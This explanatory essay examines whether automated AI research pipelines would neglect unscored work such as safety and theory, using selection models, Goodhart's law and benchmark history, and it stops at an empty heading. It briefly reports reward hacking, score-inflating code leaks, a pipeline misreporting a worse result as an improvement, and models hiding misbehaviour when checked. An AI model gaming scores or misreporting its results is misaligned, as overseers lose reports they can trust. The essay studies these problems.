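# Which research directions automated AI research would neglect

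## Automated research pipelines and three meanings of neglect

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose ideas for research on AI, choose among them, write and run the experiments, and judge the results. An *automated research pipeline* is a system of AI agents that does all of this with little human help. A *research agent* is a language model with tools, such as a literature search or a program for running code, that carries out one or more of these stages. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) add in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the system, not a person, must select the next action within its stage, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

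Leading AI companies already hand a good deal of their research work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure was below 1% in February, and none of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). People there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

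AI also partly influences those choices. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

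A pipeline that generates more ideas than it can test has to choose among them, and it mostly chooses by a numerical score. *Scored work* is research whose success a quick, agreed measurement can show, such as whether a new training method lowers the error rate. *Unscored work* has no such measurement, because nobody has a quick test for whether a new definition will prove fruitful, for example, or whether an explanation of a network's inner workings is right. So if machines do much of AI research, what gets studied may depend on what they can score. People worry most often that safety, interpretability and theory will be neglected. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests, without data, that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because it is harder to measure, for instance when a model hides its misbehaviour.

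### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, is a pipeline that takes research from the first idea to a finished, reviewed paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The template-based version starts from working code that a person provides, and the template-free version writes its own code. "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper produced by the template-based version, illustrates the process.

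**Idea generation.** A person first picks the subfield and the code template. Here the template was a small program that trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data, on two-dimensional points forming four simple shapes. The language model receives this code, one or two seed ideas and the list of ideas it has already produced. It is instructed to propose something it can "feasibly investigate with the code provided", with no further data or resources. It then writes a title and an experimental plan, and rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The denoising idea got 9, 8 and 8. The model is therefore unlikely to propose a question that this code cannot test, so such questions tend to be excluded before any scoring. The template-free version depends less on existing code, but the model is still instructed to make proposals that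 an academic lab could afford and a top conference would publish.

In the **novelty check**, a language model receives the idea and the results of up to ten rounds of searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and judges the idea novel or not novel. The system discards ideas that overlap too much with existing papers. The check covers only whether someone has done the work before, not whether it is worth doing. Of 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

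Someone or something must then choose which surviving ideas to pursue. When Yamada and colleagues prepared three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, people chose two ideas from a pool of 25 in core machine learning and one from a pool of 136 in applied work. They looked for ideas that fit the workshop's theme and that current language models could realistically carry out. The applied idea suited a pest-detection dataset that the team had chosen partly because it was easy to use. The team points out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, among many others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the system's autonomy, but in this demonstration people did the most selective filtering, and the convenience of a dataset already influenced what they chose.

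**Experiments.** This stage takes the plan, the code and the results of the unmodified baseline, and produces measurements, plots and notes. The template-based version runs up to five experiments in order and tries to repair any that crash. The template-free version builds a tree of program variants in four phases: a first working prototype, tuning of the training settings, the main research agenda, and ablations (removing parts to see which ones matter). A language model chooses which variant to extend based on performance metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of each phase, a model judge selects one variant to carry forward. According to the paper's supplement, tuning ends once the code beats the baseline on metrics that the language model itself defined just after the idea stage. The main text gives a softer test, stable training on at least two datasets.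 Under either test, the pipeline needs something to measure before it can move on.

In the write-up stage, a language model writes a paper in conference format from the notes, numbers and plots, with up to twenty rounds of searching for citations. For the denoising paper, the key number measured how far the generated points were from the true shapes, so lower was better. It fell from 0.989 to 0.862 on the dinosaur. On a pair of moons it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement".

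**Automated review.** A language model writes five reviews of the finished PDF under the guidelines of the NeurIPS conference, then merges them in the role of chair. It gives scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score, and a decision to accept or reject. Its decisions agree with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. The review happens too late to affect which ideas were tested, but the team also used these scores to compare configurations of The AI Scientist, so the scores can influence what later versions produce.

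Such a pipeline can do more than pursue improvements. Of the three workshop papers, the one that reviewers rated above the acceptance threshold reported a negative result. Another of the templates concerns grokking, the sudden jump in a model's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fit its training data, and it suits open-ended analysis better than optimisation. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, the grokking papers averaged 3.4 from the automated reviewer, against 2.97 for diffusion and 2.89 for language modelling. With GPT-4o, grokking came second, so the order is only weak evidence. In both cases, though, a person had supplied the question at the start. The workshop had invited negative results, and the team gave the system the workshop's theme as its prompt.

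### Scores, proxies and the three directions

Five terms recur from here on, and The AI Scientist supplies examples of most of them.

A *benchmark* is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare methods. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problems from software projects on GitHub, and a system scores higher the more of them it fixes.

A *score* is the number a pipeline uses to rank ideas or results, like the 0.862 on the dinosaur.

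A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. The 0.862 is a proxy for the quality of the generated samples, which is itself a distant proxy for whether the method would help with real images. A proxy can improve when its target does not. In the language-modelling template, the score reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Yamada and colleagues describe a common failure in which the generated code leaks the upcoming text to the model, which then scores extremely well without learning anything useful.

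*Hill-climbing* means changing a method repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score. For example, an agent might double the learning rate, see accuracy rise from 81% to 82%, keep the change, and then try another change on the new version.

An *idea filter* is a step that decides which proposed ideas to test with an experiment. Examples include the novelty check and the human choice of one idea out of 136. Rejected ideas produce no results, so nobody can look up later what their experiments would have shown.

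Alignment research, a central part of AI safety, studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of the difficulty is that a system that behaves well in tests might not do so when nobody is checking.

Interpretability research studies what the internal quantities of a trained network represent and how the network computes its answers from them. A typical result is an explanation, such as how a model adds two numbers, and someone then has to judge whether the explanation is true and complete.

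Machine learning theory is the mathematical study of why learning methods work and when they fail. Its results include theorems, such as a limit on a model's error on new data given the number of training examples, and the definitions needed to state those theorems.

### Share, amount and worth

People who say that automation will neglect a direction can mean at least three things, and these can come apart completely.

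A research direction suffers *relative neglect* when its share of total research effort falls, and *absolute neglect* when the amount of effort it gets falls. In the third sense, a direction is neglected when it gets less effort than its value justifies, whether or not its share or amount is falling.

Suppose that all AI research comes to 100 units of effort and that one direction gets 30 of them. Automation then multiplies total research by ten, and the direction's share falls from 30% to 6%, which is 60 of the 1,000 units. This is relative neglect without absolute neglect, because the direction's share has fallen by four fifths but its amount has doubled. In general, the new amount equals the old amount times the growth of the total times the ratio of the new share to the old, here 30 × 10 × 0.2. Under tenfold growth, the amount would fall only if the share dropped below 3%.

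Whether 60 units is enough depends on how the need for the work grows. All other research has meanwhile grown from 70 units to 940, more than a thirteenfold increase. If the direction is safety, and every unit of other research creates new safety problems, then keeping pace would take about 400 units, and 60 is far too few. If the direction is instead a body of theory with a fixed list of useful questions, 60 units may be more than enough. Many disagreements about neglect probably come mainly from different views of what the need is proportional to, rather than from different forecasts of shares.

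Different kinds of evidence bear on different meanings of neglect. Experiments that count the topics among machine-generated ideas, or among the ideas that pass a filter, can show that a direction gets a smaller share than human researchers would have given it. They don't show that it gets fewer ideas, since the pipeline may generate far more in total. Studies of citations and published papers also mostly measure shares, unless they report totals. Many studies measure only *idea diversity*, meaning how widely a set of ideas is spread over topics or kinds of method. A fall in diversity is evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular direction, such as safety or theory, is neglected.

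Measuring the amount of work in a research direction requires totals, which are mostly held inside companies. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies and outside bodies could track. The most direct is the headcount of researchers by team, which would show a safety team shrinking. Headcount will become harder to interpret as agents take over more of the work, because ten people with a thousand agents may do more research than fifty people did before. The proposed measures of computing power and researchers' time also look promising, but they sort effort by activity (training, evaluation, writing code, meetings) and would need a further label to show how much went to interpretability. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing how well AI systems perform on safety research tasks and on capabilities research tasks. A widening gap would be an early reason to expect safety's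 share of research to fall, though it would not measure that share.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week of data from one company cannot show a trend, and the percentage cannot be converted into an amount of computing power without the total. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training frontier models, so this share does not directly measure the effort going into safety.

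Neglect in the third sense depends on a judgement of what the work is worth, so counting ideas, people or processors cannot establish it. Evidence that bears on that judgement includes past cases in which a direction scored badly for years and then proved important, and experts' views on where one more researcher would do the most good. Finding that a score correlates poorly with eventual importance would also help, but only to a limited extent, because it would show that selecting by that score leads to mistakes without showing which directions those mistakes harm.

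## How selection by score changes the mix of research

Selecting ideas by an inaccurate score leads to mistakes, and these are spread unevenly if the score is less accurate in some research directions than in others. A filter can therefore exclude a direction without being biased against it, if it predicts the worth of ideas less accurately there and the pipeline has many more ideas than it can test.

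### An unbiased filter

Suppose that the true worth of an idea, v, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody can observe v in advance, so the filter relies on a signal, such as a language model's rating, that has correlation r with v. If the signal is s standard deviations above average, the best estimate of v is r × s. An idea with s = 2 gets an estimate of 1.6 if r is 0.8, but only 0.8 if r is 0.4, because a weaker signal justifies a smaller departure from the average. Across many ideas the estimates have standard deviation r, so they cluster more tightly around zero where the filter predicts badly.

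Suppose there are 1,000 ideas and enough computing power to test 100 of them. A scored direction supplies 700 ideas, with r = 0.8, and an unscored direction supplies 300, with r = 0.4. Worth has the same distribution in both. Keeping the 100 ideas with the highest estimates puts the cutoff near 0.88. A scored idea is above the cutoff if its signal is at least 1.1 standard deviations above average, which is true of about 13.7% of scored ideas. For an unscored idea, the signal must be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, which is true of only 1.4%. The filter therefore keeps about 96 scored ideas and 4 unscored ones, while someone who could see v directly would keep about 70 and 30.

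The estimates contain no systematic error, and no other rule using the same signals would give this batch a higher expected total worth. The unscored direction has the same proportion of excellent ideas, but the filter cannot identify them.

The result depends heavily on how selective the pipeline is. With 10 places instead of 100, the cutoff rises to about 1.75, and fewer than one batch in 500 has an unscored idea that gets through. With 700 places the effect reverses, and the filter keeps about 80% of unscored ideas and 66% of scored ones, because few unscored ideas look bad enough to reject. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that both effects occur for any two groups of candidates with equal true quality and unequal measurement noise. Cheaper experiments should therefore help unscored work, unless the number of proposals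 grows faster than the cost of experiments falls.

The two correlations here are invented, but there is reason to expect a similar gap between capabilities and alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a deployed model would do something harmful, which nobody can safely find out by trying it. So the researcher has to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how informative they are. This is a reason to expect a lower r for alignment research, but not a measurement of it, and alignment research also includes plenty of crisp tasks.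 Bowkis and colleagues also think human judgement on the hardest fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed. If so, a filter trained on human ratings would be biased as well as noisy.

### Repeated selection

If the ideas that succeed in one round seed the next, the new proposals have the same mix as the survivors. With pass rates of 13.7% for scored ideas and 1.4% for unscored ones, the unscored direction's odds fall almost tenfold each round. They start at 3 to 7, then drop to about 4 to 96 after one round and about 1 to 200 after two. If the pipeline always tests the best 100 of each new 1,000, the fall is steeper because more of the competition now comes from scored ideas. The cutoff rises to about 1.01, and only about one test in 400 goes to an unscored idea in the second round. If each batch of proposals instead has the original proportions, the unscored share stays at 4%.

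Training the filter on data that earlier decisions have already sorted can make things worse. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) takes its name from this difficulty. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge grants bail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates the chance of a good outcome among approved cases, which may be quite different from the chance among all cases. Statisticians often correct for this by giving extra weight to approved cases that resemble the rejected ones. But that works only if every kind of case had some chance of approval, because otherwise some kinds have no approved cases to reweight.

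An idea filter trained on its pipeline's own experiments is in this position. In the illustration, its training data contains 96 scored results for every 4 unscored ones. Suppose this training raises its r for scored ideas from 0.8 to 0.9 but leaves its r for unscored ideas at 0.4. The unscored direction then gets about 2 places instead of 4, although its ideas are as good as before and the filter rates them as accurately as before.

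De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a repair and tried it on data from calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The repair records a type of case as a true negative in the training data if experts consistently screen it out. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model without the repair did very badly in part of its range, which the team saw only when they also tested it on the screened-out cases. The repair makes sense when the experts agree because they know something. It would be risky in research, where it would record a direction that everyone has ignored as one that has failed.

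Selective labels also make the damage hard to detect. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution that relies on differences between human decision-makers, but a pipeline with a single filter has no such differences.

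### Goodhart's law

The filter in the illustration discounts weak signals, but many rankings don't. Suppose each rating equals true worth plus random noise, with more noise for unscored ideas, and the pipeline takes the highest ratings. With the same correlations as before, it would keep about 63 unscored ideas and 37 scored ones, because the extra noise gives more of the unscored ideas very high ratings. So which direction loses depends not only on r but also on whether the ranking adjusts for it.

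Most of the extra unscored ideas would disappoint. An unscored idea with a rating of 2 has an expected worth of only 0.32, against 1.28 for a scored idea with the same rating. This is one form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect a pipeline.

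*Regressional Goodhart* is the form just described. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so whatever scores highest on the proxy tends to do less well on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount each measurement. In a research pipeline, though, that discount cuts the unscored direction from 63 places to 4, even though it is correct for each idea.

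*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection or optimisation goes so far that the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Hill-climbing makes this more likely because each accepted change takes the system further from the cases in which people first checked the proxy. In the *causal* variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, if careful papers tend to have long appendices, an agent that lengthens its appendices will raise its rating without becoming more careful. In the *adversarial* variant, someone knows what the proxy is and games it.

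How much harm this does depends on rare, very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a metric too far can be useless for the true goal (their *weak* Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the *strong* law), depending on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. Harm is more likely when that tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites further work in which the result also depends on how that tail compares with the tail of the goal itself. Under the normal distributions of the illustration, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, but this may not hold for a scored research direction. The code that leaked upcoming text to The AI Scientist's language model produced an excellent score and no learning, and an idea filter trained on such results would send even more experiments to the direction that produced them.

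### Effort inside a project

A project that passes the filter may still lose its unscored parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay a worker when only some of the worker's tasks can be measured. One example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test results. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, the more attention a worker gives one task, the harder it is to attend to the others, so stronger rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work.

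When measurement of the first task is exact and the second task is unmeasurable, the best reward per unit of measured work comes to

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra measured unit displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is one half, the best reward is 4, well below the 10 that the measured work is worth. If d is 1, the formula gives −2, and the employer should not reward the measured work at all.

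Their first proposition covers an extreme case of this. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. For a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to spend all of those hours on punctuality. The homeowner therefore does best by offering no bonus, even though punctuality can be measured well.

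This remedy relies on a worker who does some good work without being rewarded for it, and it is unclear how far AI agents would do the same. A program that only hill-climbs on a score has nothing to do once the score is removed. A language model that follows instructions is probably more like the contractor, though training on scores may have made it less so.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents. Each quality of an agent's output has a true weight, w, and each quality the evaluation covers also has a reward weight. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. A covered quality counts for λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × w, and an uncovered one for only (1 − λ) × w. Suppose accuracy and insight matter equally in an agent's report,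 but the evaluation covers only accuracy. If λ = 0.5, the reward weight equals w, and quality grows as the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into accuracy and 20% into insight, instead of the ideal even split. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities never get more effort than they should, and usually get less.

They also argue that evaluation will cover less and less of an agent's work as agents gain tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds a new quality to check. If one pair in five interacts, there are at least 19 qualities to check with 10 tools and 1,090 with 100. As a forecast of harm, this seems too pessimistic, because it doesn't account for how much each quality matters.

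Some experimental evidence supports the basic pattern. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared runs in which agents optimised a given metric with runs in which the experimenters only recorded it. The two agents specialised strongly in whichever metric they had to optimise, and higher reasoning effort improved performance on only some metrics. The metrics were different measures of the same task, so the results are evidence about how agents work within a project, not about which projects a pipeline would choose.

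### Changing the assumptions

The illustration assumes that ideas in the two directions are worth the same on average. For a split of 96 to 4 to match true worth, unscored ideas would have to be worth about 1.1 standard deviations less on average, which is a lot. If they are instead worth half a standard deviation more, and the filter takes this into account, the unscored direction gets about 30 places, while a ranking by true worth would give it about 51. If unscored ideas vary twice as much in worth, with more failures and more breakthroughs, they again get about 30 places, while a ranking by true worth would give them about 63. People who defend theory or basic safety research by pointing to its rare large successes are in effect assuming this wider variation.

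Another assumption is that the two directions share a single budget. They affect each other only because they compete for the same 100 places, so a company that funds its safety team separately fixes the split before any filter runs. The size of the budget matters too. If people used to test 70 scored and 30 unscored ideas, and a pipeline with this filter runs ten times as many experiments on ten times as many ideas, it tests about 957 and 43. Unscored ideas are then severely neglected relative to scored ones, but not in absolute terms, since more of them are tested than before.

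The filter also treats each batch as the last, so it gives no weight to what a test might teach. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong even when all the data are accurate. In its model, several researchers choose among projects over two periods, and everyone sees the first period's results before choosing again. Suppose there are five projects, each with a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 3 and a 10% chance of being worth 10. If nobody knows what any project is worth, the researchers spread out, find the best of the five, and earn about 7.5 each on average. If they know from the start that one project is worth 3, choosing it twice earns a certain 6, while a researcher who explores alone can expect only 5.6. Everyone therefore chooses the known project and earns 6 instead of about 7.5,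 and nobody finds a project worth 10.

In their laboratory experiment, revealing a middling project reduced a group's chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. They found a similar pattern in research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. When early work had turned up a promising but second-rate gene, a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely, and came 2.8 years later on average, than when early work had found only weak candidates. As further evidence, they use the fact that only some human genes also occur in mice. Those genes are cheaper to study and tend to attract research earlier.

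In AI research, a benchmark that offers steady gains might be the equivalent of the middling project. But much of the effect in the model comes from free riding, in which each researcher hopes others will explore. A company that runs all the agents could avoid this by valuing what they learn. The problem remains between companies, though Hoelzemann and colleagues find that it weakens when rivals who copy a discovery earn less from it.

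### Reserved places and bonuses for uncertainty

One simple way to change the filter is a quota, which reserves places for the unscored direction. Another is an uncertainty bonus, which adds to each estimate a multiple of the standard deviation that remains after seeing the signal. This standard deviation is √(1 − r²), or 0.6 for scored ideas and about 0.92 for unscored ones, so the bonus favours the unscored direction.

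| How the pipeline chooses 100 of the 1,000 ideas | Scored | Unscored | Expected total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true worth (impossible in practice) | 70 | 30 | 176 |
| By best estimate | 96 | 4 | 127 |
| By best estimate plus one remaining standard deviation | 83 | 17 | 125 |
| By best estimate, with 30 places reserved for unscored ideas | 70 | 30 | 119 |
| By raw rating, without any discount for noise | 37 | 63 | 95 |

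The bonus roughly quadruples the number of unscored ideas in the batch and lowers the batch's expected worth by less than 2%. The loss is small because the bonus swaps ideas near the cutoff, where the estimates are nearly equal. Doubling the bonus would give the unscored direction about 39 places, more than its share of the proposals.

The quota lowers the quality of the selected research by about 6% compared with selecting by the best estimates, and raises it by about a quarter compared with selecting by raw ratings. Emelianov and colleagues prove a general version of the second result. When a selector ignores differences in noise, equal pass rates for the two groups always raise the average quality of those selected. So a quota might improve the research as well as diversify it, but only where the existing filter fails to discount noise. In the raw-rating case, the gain comes from the places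 reserved for scored ideas.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and should reward the first more strongly for results. In research, this would mean separate agents and separate budgets for scored and unscored work, with no competition between them on a single score. The result would be something like a quota.

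*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared ways of choosing applicants to interview, using data from a large company. Human recruiters gave 9.4% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired would have given them 4.2%, and one that added a bonus for uncertainty about that prediction would have given them 24.3%. The company hired about 10% of the applicants its recruiters selected, compared with an estimated 32% for plain prediction and 27% with the bonus. The algorithm with the bonus selected better applicants than plain prediction with group quotas did.

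Hiring differs from unscored research, however, because an interview soon ends in a hire or a rejection, and the algorithm can learn from either. An experiment on an unscored idea may produce a result that nobody can grade for years, if ever. A bonus for uncertainty would then keep favoring ideas that stay uncertain after the experiments, and later choices wouldn't improve as promised. A quota doesn't depend on such learning, so it is probably safer for work whose value takes a long time to establish. Somebody still has to decide how large the quota should be, and Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources among research directions as one of the fuzzy tasks that people are bad at supervising.

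## How benchmarks steered human machine learning research

People have selected machine learning research by score since the late 1980s, so there are decades of evidence about the effects. Human research is also the baseline for any claim about automation, because people may already have been neglecting a direction that automated research neglects. Automated pipelines also take a good deal from human research. The AI Scientist, for example, reviews its papers using guidelines written for a human conference.

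### Common data, one number, a public ranking

Benchmarks began as a way for a funder to see what its money was buying. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the history from archives and 45 interviews. Until the mid-1980s DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, gave a few leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, and rival schools had no agreed way to settle disputes. Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that it attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did.

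In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition. DARPA would choose the task, and each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, organised the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical model, called a hidden Markov model, from the company BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

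Other fields copied the arrangement, and it has changed little. Researchers train their methods on one part of a published dataset and test them on the rest, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. The main reward is now publication. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences.

Competing on benchmarks favours small changes to whatever is already winning, because the easiest way to beat a record is to start from the method that holds it. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that someone with a different approach has to introduce a new idea and also match an established method whose settings and software have been refined for years. They quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who likens machine learning to a massively parallel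 search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest.

Even the way papers present results can lead researchers to neglect a goal. Early machine learning papers often plotted a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good. Koch and Peterson describe how tables of final accuracy largely replaced these plots. Researchers then gave little credit for learning from little data, even though it is just as measurable as accuracy.

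### A few datasets for most of the work

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how far researchers converge on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a partly crowdsourced catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, which they grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 if every paper uses the same one.

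Dataset use within machine learning tasks was already highly concentrated in 2015, and the concentration rose noticeably but not dramatically by 2020. Koch and colleagues estimate that the Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, rose by 0.113 over that period, after adjusting for the size and age of tasks. The median coefficient across tasks in 2020 was 0.6. A task would have that coefficient if papers used its five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. Two of those datasets differ by 24 uses on average, and the average dataset has 20 uses, so the coefficient is 24 / (2 × 20), or 0.6. With a split of 46, 26, 13, 10 and 5, it would be about 0.11 lower.

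Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their methods on data made for image generation. Yet for most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed, so people were building suitable datasets that others mostly didn't use. Publishing a benchmark for a neglected question may therefore not be enough to get researchers to work on it. The source of a dataset may matter as well, since datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all use.

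Language research was a partial exception. Its tasks relied much less on borrowed data, and concentration rose more slowly, or perhaps not at all, depending on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make. If that is right, concentration depends partly on how hard it is to make new benchmarks, and AI might make that easier.

Later studies suggest the pattern has persisted. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that papers on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, test on an average of about 2.9 datasets. A few benchmarks dominate that field too, and many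 other datasets are rarely used.

People can study many questions with one dataset, so this evidence doesn't show that any particular research question is neglected. But research agents learn from this literature, and an agent that has read thousands of papers using the same dataset will probably try that dataset first. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) worry that benchmarks could push AI "co-scientists" towards a monoculture. They propose keeping benchmarks diverse by making sure that a model's score on one is hard to predict from existing evaluations.

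### Methods, topics and values that lost ground

Koch and Peterson also tracked five approaches to AI across 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. Before 2013, several families of methods competed, each with its own strengths. For example, decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines, which separate classes of data by the widest possible margin, had attractive mathematical guarantees. Papers on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed flat.

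This neglect was only relative, because output stayed flat while the field as a whole grew very fast. Koch and Peterson treat the flat output as an effective decline in relevance, which is reasonable if the question is who sets the field's direction.

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million articles on the preprint server arXiv. They used an algorithm to sort the words in the papers' abstracts into topics, 557 of which they kept. They then measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two. A field can look diverse on the second measure even if almost everyone works on one topic, as long as a few papers cover unusual ones.

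"A Narrowing of AI Research?" concludes that the diversity of topics in AI research had recently stagnated, even though the field had grown so fast that about 60% of the AI papers in the dataset appeared after 2018. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research and more influential. Companies specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, applications such as health, and the ethical and social implications of AI.

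That last finding is the closest these studies come to showing neglect of something like safety, but it only compares companies with everyone else. Across the whole field, a growing share of AI research from the mid-2010s dealt with security and privacy, including attacks that fool deep learning systems. Work on AI and society also grew, while the share of symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and concepts, fell. So at least some research related to safety grew as a share of the field while benchmarks dominated it.

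In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what successful papers present as good research. They selected 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and identified 59 values, or qualities the papers treated as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a need in society. One paper discussed possible negative effects, and another only mentioned them.

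Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The sample consists of highly cited papers, which researchers wrote to persuade reviewers, so it is better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what researchers cared about.

These studies can't isolate the effect of benchmarks. Graphics chips, very large datasets and corporate money arrived at about the same time, and there is no version of the field without leaderboards to compare against. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* offers a plausible account in which the causes reinforced one another. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large neural networks were unusually good at achieving. Those networks were also hard to understand and therefore hard to judge in any other way, so researchers relied on benchmarks even more.

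These four studies also cover nothing after 2021. Work from 2026 describes researchers who still organise their field around benchmark scores but trust them less. Lotfi and colleagues write that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026, scoring close to the maximum, and that researchers usually responded by making new ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks that get highlighted are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and especially mathematics. If pipelines optimise for such benchmarks, they will inherit that emphasis, and their gains will also be labelled as general.

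### The hardware lottery

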